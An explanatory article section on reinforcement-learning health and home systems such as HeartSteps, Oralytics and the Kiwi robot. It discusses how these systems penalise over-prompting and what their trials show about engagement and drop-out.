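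Companies have a practical reason to find out whether users would knowingly keep teaching an assistant. Users who don't know that it learns from their corrections may get tired of correcting a particular answer, but they can't decide that teaching the assistant is tiresome or futile. The volume of data therefore reflects engagement with the product. To measure participation, a company would have to tell a randomly chosen group of users what their corrections are for, let them opt out, and record how many still correct the assistant some months later.

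## Health and home systems used for weeks or months

A health app usually learns from what people do after it acts, unlike a game agent trained on people's opinions of its moves. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, counts a person's steps after each decision to send or hold back a suggestion. Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, uses data from an electric toothbrush. Users don't have to press a button to give rewards, so the data can keep arriving for months.

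A health app also prompts the same person who supplies its reward, and each prompt can change how that person responds to later ones. A suggestion to walk may get someone walking on Monday but only annoy them by Friday. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that intervening too often can burden people, lead to habituation (they stop noticing the prompts) and cause them to disengage. An app that maximised only the next half-hour's steps would tend to prompt too often, because a prompt rarely reduces the steps someone takes in that half-hour.

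### The burden term in HeartSteps

Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe the algorithm for the app's second version. Five times a day, it decides whether to send an activity suggestion. Its reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes. To keep track of how much it has been prompting someone, it uses a running total called the *dosage*, X:

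Xₜ₊₁ = 0.95Xₜ + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision, or 0.95Xₜ if not.

Each suggestion adds 1 to the dosage, and that contribution shrinks by 5% at every later decision, so about half of it remains after a little under three days. A person who got a suggestion at every decision would approach a dosage of 20. In data from the first version of the app, people with a higher recent dosage seemed to respond less to the next suggestion.

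The app sends a suggestion with a probability equal to its confidence that

benefit now > η(X), where η(X) = γ[H(X, 0) − H(X, 1)].

The benefit is the suggestion's effect on the next half-hour's reward. H(X, 1) is the expected later reward if the app sends the suggestion, H(X, 0) is the expected later reward if it doesn't, and γ is the discount factor. The burden term η is therefore the amount by which sending a suggestion reduces later reward.

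Suppose each unit of dosage lowers the expected reward at every later decision by 0.04, because suggestions work less well on someone who has had many of them. If the app sends no other messages, a suggestion now raises the dosage by 1 at the next decision, by 0.95 at the one after, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the burden term is

0.04 × (0.9 + 0.9² × 0.95 + 0.9³ × 0.95² + …) = 0.04 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.855) ≈ 0.25.

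Suppose that at lunchtime the app estimates that a suggestion would raise the reward by 0.30, or about 35% more steps, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Without accounting for future effects, the app would calculate a 93% probability that the suggestion would help. With a burden term of 0.25, it calculates only a 60% probability that the benefit exceeds the burden, so it sends the suggestion with a probability of 0.6. If the burden term were 0.60, the probability that the benefit exceeds the burden would fall to 7%.

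The algorithm keeps the probability between 0.1 and 0.8 so that it continues to experiment and researchers can analyse the data afterwards. In this example, it would use 0.8 without the burden term and 0.1 with the larger burden term. The burden term works like the penalty for asking a question in an assistance game, but HeartSteps estimates it each night from the person's data and the earlier trial.

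In simulations based on the first trial, this algorithm earned more reward for 29 of 37 simulated participants than one that considered only the next half-hour. The two algorithms also modelled step counts differently, so the burden term may not account for all of the gain.

### What happened to the response

The first HeartSteps trial involved 37 sedentary adults and lasted 42 days. The app didn't learn; it sent a suggestion with a fixed probability of 0.3 at each decision. Researchers call this design a *micro-randomised trial* because it randomises each decision instead of assigning each person to a group. This lets them compare steps after a suggestion with steps at similar moments without one.

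*Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) reports that, on average, suggestions increased steps over the next 30 minutes, and suggestions to walk increased them more than suggestions to break up sitting. But Liao and colleagues report strong evidence that the effect shrank the longer people were in the study.

The effect may have shrunk because people were tired of the suggestions or because the novelty had worn off. They may also have needed the suggestions less, since someone who already walks every lunchtime gains nothing from a reminder. Total daily steps would help separate these explanations. If steps stayed high while the effect of suggestions fell, the person may have formed a new habit. If both fell, the person had probably lost interest.

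Ten of the trial's 37 participants never interacted with the app, although they had enrolled and received a tracker. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* excluded them and reanalysed the data from the other 27. Counting the ten as retained would greatly overstate how many people were using the app.

Liao and colleagues also published early results from eight people using the learning version, who had been in the study for 18 to 75 days. Seven walked more in the half-hour after each decision than they had during their first week, when they wore a tracker but didn't have the app. The average increase across all eight was 125 steps. Without a comparison group, it's unclear whether the learning algorithm, or even the suggestions, caused the increase. The app had other features, and people who join a walking study may already intend to walk more.

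The records of two participants show the algorithm reacting too slowly. One responded strongly at first and received many suggestions. That response began to fade around 10 July, but the app didn't start sending fewer until about 16 July. For the other participant, the estimated benefit of suggestions fell below zero, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 0.2 and 0.4. Ignoring the suggestions was this person's main way to signal that they weren't working, and it had little effect. Even at the minimum probability of 0.1, someone available at all five daily decisions would get a suggestion every two days on average. Liao and colleagues were revising the algorithm in response to both cases.

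#### Longer trials

Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, list three later HeartSteps trials, with 59 people for six months, 60 for nine months and 79 for a year. Descriptions of the second version conflict. Xu and colleagues list the 59 as cardiac patients, while Liao and colleagues describe a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure. *Did we personalize?* (2023) reports 91 users. Without an agreed starting number, readers can't work out what share of participants stayed to the end.

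Analyses of long trials can also leave out the people who lost interest. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* studied ten people from the year-long trial, chosen partly because less than 40% of their data was missing. Choosing people this way helps with modelling how engagement varies from day to day, but it can't show how engagement changes in a typical participant. In *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise designers to keep disengaged participants in the data they use to simulate future trials. An algorithm tested only on enthusiastic simulated users might send real users far too many prompts.

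A newer trial, ADAPT, tests HeartSteps with cardiac rehabilitation patients for about three months. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) explains that the system offers activity suggestions at two decision times a day. Including morning messages and planning prompts, participants get an average of two randomised messages a day. They also get daily and weekly surveys. The researchers record survey completion separately from app use and physical activity, so they can see whether someone who stops answering surveys keeps walking. They will use the data to prepare a reinforcement-learning trial aimed at lasting activity.

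### A penalty for prompting in Oralytics

Oralytics handles burden more simply, with a fixed penalty. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the reward as

R = Q − C.

Q is brushing quality, measured as the number of seconds spent brushing minus the number spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. C is the penalty, which applies only when the app sends a prompt:

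- add ξ₁ if the person's recent brushing quality averages more than 111 and their recent prompt average is above 0.5;
- add ξ₂ if their recent prompt average is above 0.8, however well they brush.

The researchers planned to set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100. The averages cover the last 14 decisions, or one week, and each decision counts 13/14 as much as the one after it. If someone got a prompt at each of the last seven decisions and none at the seven before, their prompt average is 0.63, compared with 0.37 if the prompts came in the first half of the week instead.

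Suppose a woman has a prompt average of 0.63 and a brushing average of 120, and a prompt tonight would raise her brushing quality from 120 to 130. After a penalty of 100, the reward for sending it is 130 − 100 = 30. The reward for sending nothing is 120, so the app should not send the prompt. Her brother has the same prompt average but a brushing average of 60. A prompt that raises his brushing quality from 60 to 70 carries no penalty, so the app should send it. If his prompt average were above 0.8, the penalty would reduce the reward for the same prompt to 70 − 100 = −30, and the app should not send it.

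A penalty of 100 nearly amounts to a ban, since dentists recommend brushing for only 120 seconds. In practice the limits are less sharp, because the algorithm learns from the penalised rewards with a linear model, which smooths the jump at each threshold.

Trella and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users, who brushed worst without it in every setting. But these users became less responsive at exactly the thresholds that trigger the penalty. The simulation was based on the brushing of 13 people who had never received a prompt, so it contained no evidence about how real people tire of prompts. The test shows that the penalty helps if people react to prompts as the designers assumed.

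#### Seventy days of brushing

The first Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient took part for 70 days, and the algorithm made two decisions a day for each of them. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed data from only 72 patients, because an engineering fault had spoiled the data from the other seven.

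Because there were only 140 decisions per person, the researchers combined everyone's data to train one shared model, whereas Cobot had a separate value function for each user. In a simulation based on the trial, the shared model did slightly better than separate ones, with an average brushing quality of 69.7 compared with 69.4. But sharing a model means that one person's behaviour has little influence on the prompts they get. The algorithm updated the model only once a week, so a participant would have had trouble noticing any effect.

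The algorithm did learn something. Trella and colleagues compared its estimates with those from simulated trials in which prompts had no effect in the situation they were examining. The comparison supported two findings:

- Prompts helped in the evening for people who had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before.
- Prompts didn't help in the morning for people who had been brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app.

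People in the second situation may not have needed prompts, or may have received too many. The penalty for prompting good brushers may also have pushed the algorithm towards this conclusion. A third apparent finding, about bad brushers in the morning, could easily be due to chance.

#### Prompts that came too late

A prompt can fail even if the person is willing to respond, because it may arrive too late. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studied 69 participants from the same trial. Each person gave their usual brushing times before the trial began, and the app used those times throughout. Participants brushed in 56.4% of the half-day periods, and the app sent a prompt in 34.3%. In 47.6% of the periods with both, the person brushed before the prompt arrived.

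Only about 950 of 3,319 prompts (29%) were followed by brushing in the same period. Many people had already brushed when the prompt arrived, so the low figure doesn't by itself show that they were tired of the prompts. The remedy for bad timing is to send prompts earlier, not less often. Gullapalli and colleagues propose learning each person's changing routine and adjusting the schedule to fit. This improved the timing in tests on the trial's data and in simulation, and early results from a new trial are consistent with that.

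Each morning, the system prepared a new schedule of prompts for the rest of a person's 70 days, but the phone downloaded it only when the person opened the app. Someone who stopped opening the app would keep getting prompts from an old schedule, so the algorithm couldn't respond to the people who might need a change most.

Technical faults can also look like disengagement. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the learning algorithm was working, but another part of the system had sent some phones blank schedules. Daily dashboard checks helped staff find the fault. An app without such checks might treat missing responses as a loss of interest.

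#### What a single group can't show

The first Oralytics trial put everyone in a single group, according to *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*. Because the app sent prompts at random with known probabilities, researchers can estimate how a prompt affects the next brushing, but without a comparison group they can't tell how much better people brushed than they would have without Oralytics. Trella and colleagues analyzed the algorithm's learning and left the main health results for later.

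The trial's data also can't show drop-out in the usual way, because Gullapalli and colleagues list 140 half-day periods for each of their 69 participants, whether or not they brushed. Someone who stopped using the toothbrush after two weeks would still have 140 periods, most of them empty, and so would someone who had switched to another toothbrush and was brushing perfectly.

A new trial of personalised toothbrushing coaching has a comparison group. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a planned enrolment of 230 people and a trial period of January 2026 to September 2027. Participants will use the toothbrush for 19 weeks, and both groups will receive ordinary instruction and feedback on their brushing. Only one group will get the personalised coaching, which includes small incentives, according to Veeva's *personalized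 digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*. If that group brushes better, the trial will support the coaching package as a whole, but the improvement could be due to the incentives rather than the learning.

### Medication, messages and mood

Some trials have found that messages chosen by reinforcement learning can change people's behaviour for months. In the REINFORCE trial, patients with diabetes received text messages that the system adapted to their responses. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports that the patients took their medication more reliably over six months, especially if their blood sugar was moderately above target.

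This is better evidence than a rise in steps among eight volunteers, because participants were randomly assigned to receive the learned messages. But ordinary text messages have also improved adherence in many trials, so a benefit from learned messages doesn't by itself show that the learning helped. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* describes the DIAMANTE trial, which is better suited to testing this. Over 24 weeks, one group received adaptive messages, another received random messages, and a third had only the app. Comparing the first two groups estimates the effect of the learning, and comparing the last two estimates the effect of the messages without it.

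In both trials, the system could observe behaviour without asking patients to rate anything, but a pedometer can't measure mood. A three-arm pilot trial, *Improving adherence to an online intervention for low mood*, used reinforcement learning to personalise motivational messages based on participants' mood ratings and their use of the system. The messages might encourage a person to continue, acknowledge a feeling or point out the next session. If participants lose interest in giving feedback, the algorithm in this kind of system has less to learn from.

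The missing ratings can also bias the algorithm. Suppose 60 of 100 people feel fairly well and would rate their mood 7 out of 10, while the other 40 would rate it 4. The true average is 5.8. If 90% of the first group answer but only 40% of the second do, the average rating is 6.3. An algorithm trained on the available ratings would get most of its data from people who were doing well, and could overestimate how well its messages were working.

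Gazi and colleagues explain that the next version of HeartSteps will use people's feelings about physical activity as an outcome, because recent research links lasting activity more closely to these feelings than to short bouts of walking. This brings the reward closer to what the designers care about, but it also makes the system depend more on people's willingness to answer questions. A watch can count steps even when its wearer is bored with the study, but people have to report for themselves whether they enjoy walking.

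### A robot in the living room

A home robot is a more obvious companion than a phone notification. In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (2019), Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues put a tabletop robot called Kiwi in the homes of 17 autistic children aged 3 to 7. Kiwi's character was a space explorer who needed help getting home, and the children helped by playing mathematics games on a tablet.

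The robot used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. For each of ten games, it learned which of five difficulty levels suited the child. The reward was equal to the level if the child stayed within the allowed number of mistakes, and minus the level otherwise. At level 4, for example, the reward was 4 or −4. Negative rewards led the robot to choose easier levels. A second learning rule used the child's mistakes and requests for help to adjust how much help the robot gave.

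Kiwi used the children's performance as feedback, so they never had to rate it. But a child who enjoyed making deliberate mistakes could lead the robot to choose easier games. The robot also learned slowly. The difficulty level took more than 100 games, or about ten sessions, to begin to settle. The older of two siblings reached the hardest level and still found the games too easy.

#### Did the children stay interested?

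Sixteen of the 17 children completed the final assessments. The robots stayed in their homes for an average of 41 days, but that isn't good evidence of lasting interest because Clabaugh and colleagues planned to leave each robot in place until the child had completed at least 20 interactions. A reluctant child might therefore have kept the robot longer than an eager one.

The session counts are more useful, though the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports an average of 14.1 sessions, although the planned minimum was 20. Over 41 days, that average works out to about 2.4 sessions a week, less than half the five weekly sessions the researchers had encouraged.

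A trained coder measured engagement by watching video of the sessions and marking when a child was paying attention, responding promptly or seeking help from someone in the room. Two other people checked a fifth of the data and largely agreed. Because of technical problems, only seven of the children had enough usable video. These seven were engaged 65% of the time on average, with no upward or downward trend over the month.

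This result is encouraging, but it covers only the time children spent with the robot. If a child used the robot five times in the first week and once in the fourth, engagement per session could stay at 65% while total use fell sharply. A sample of seven may also be too small to show a modest decline. The children who ended up at easier levels were less engaged, perhaps because they played many games that were too hard before the robot adapted.

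All 16 children with final assessments improved in mathematics, by an average of about seven points on each of two tests. The study had no control group, and every child was also receiving full-time education and therapy, so the gains may have come from lessons, growing older or having taken the tests before. Even children whose difficulty level never settled improved, so the results don't show that personalisation was responsible.

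Children can also stay interested in a robot that doesn't use reinforcement learning. *A Systematic Review of Robotic Rehabilitation for Cognitive Training* describes a month-long home study by Scassellati and colleagues in which 12 autistic children used a robot for 30 minutes a day and remained engaged. That robot adjusted its activities with fixed rules. *A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy* describes another month-long study, in which eight children stayed interested despite occasional technical faults. A friendly character, new games and encouragement from parents could explain the children's interest in all three studies, and a month may be too short for the novelty to wear off.

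### Staying in a study and giving feedback

Completed questionnaires can show that people stayed in a study, but not that they used the product. *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Digital Health Studies* (2024) counts people as engaged if they completed at least one questionnaire after the first, and measures adherence by the share of questionnaires they completed. Some participants were also supposed to use treatment apps, but the researchers had no data on whether they did, so someone who never opened the app could still count as engaged. HeartSteps and Oralytics can have the reverse problem, since a tracker or toothbrush may keep recording data from people who ignore every message.

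| System | What the person can do without giving deliberate feedback | What would show more active participation | What else could keep people in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | Wear the tracker | Opening the app and answering surveys | The tracker's own step display and rewards |
| Oralytics | Use the toothbrush | Opening the app | Prizes, gifts to charity and help from staff |
| Low-mood programme | Read the messages | Rating their mood | Interest in the therapy itself |
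| Kiwi | Play the games | Starting sessions and asking for help | Novelty, parents and researchers' visits |

The other reasons for staying can be strong. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for the year-long HeartSteps trial, describes a tracker that shows fireworks when someone reaches a daily goal. A person might wear it for a year because they like the watch. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) lists chances to win a gift for oneself or a favourite charity among the planned Oralytics messages. If people respond mainly to the gifts, their response may fade when the gifts stop, even if the algorithm has learned to time its prompts well.

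Kiwi's families had even more contact with the researchers, who assembled the robot, taught them to use it and interviewed them every two weeks. A parent might switch it on because an interview was coming up, and a three-year-old might then play because the parent had switched it on. To find out whether the child would choose to keep teaching the robot, researchers could leave it in the home after the last interview, stop encouraging the family to use it, and count how often the child asks to play.
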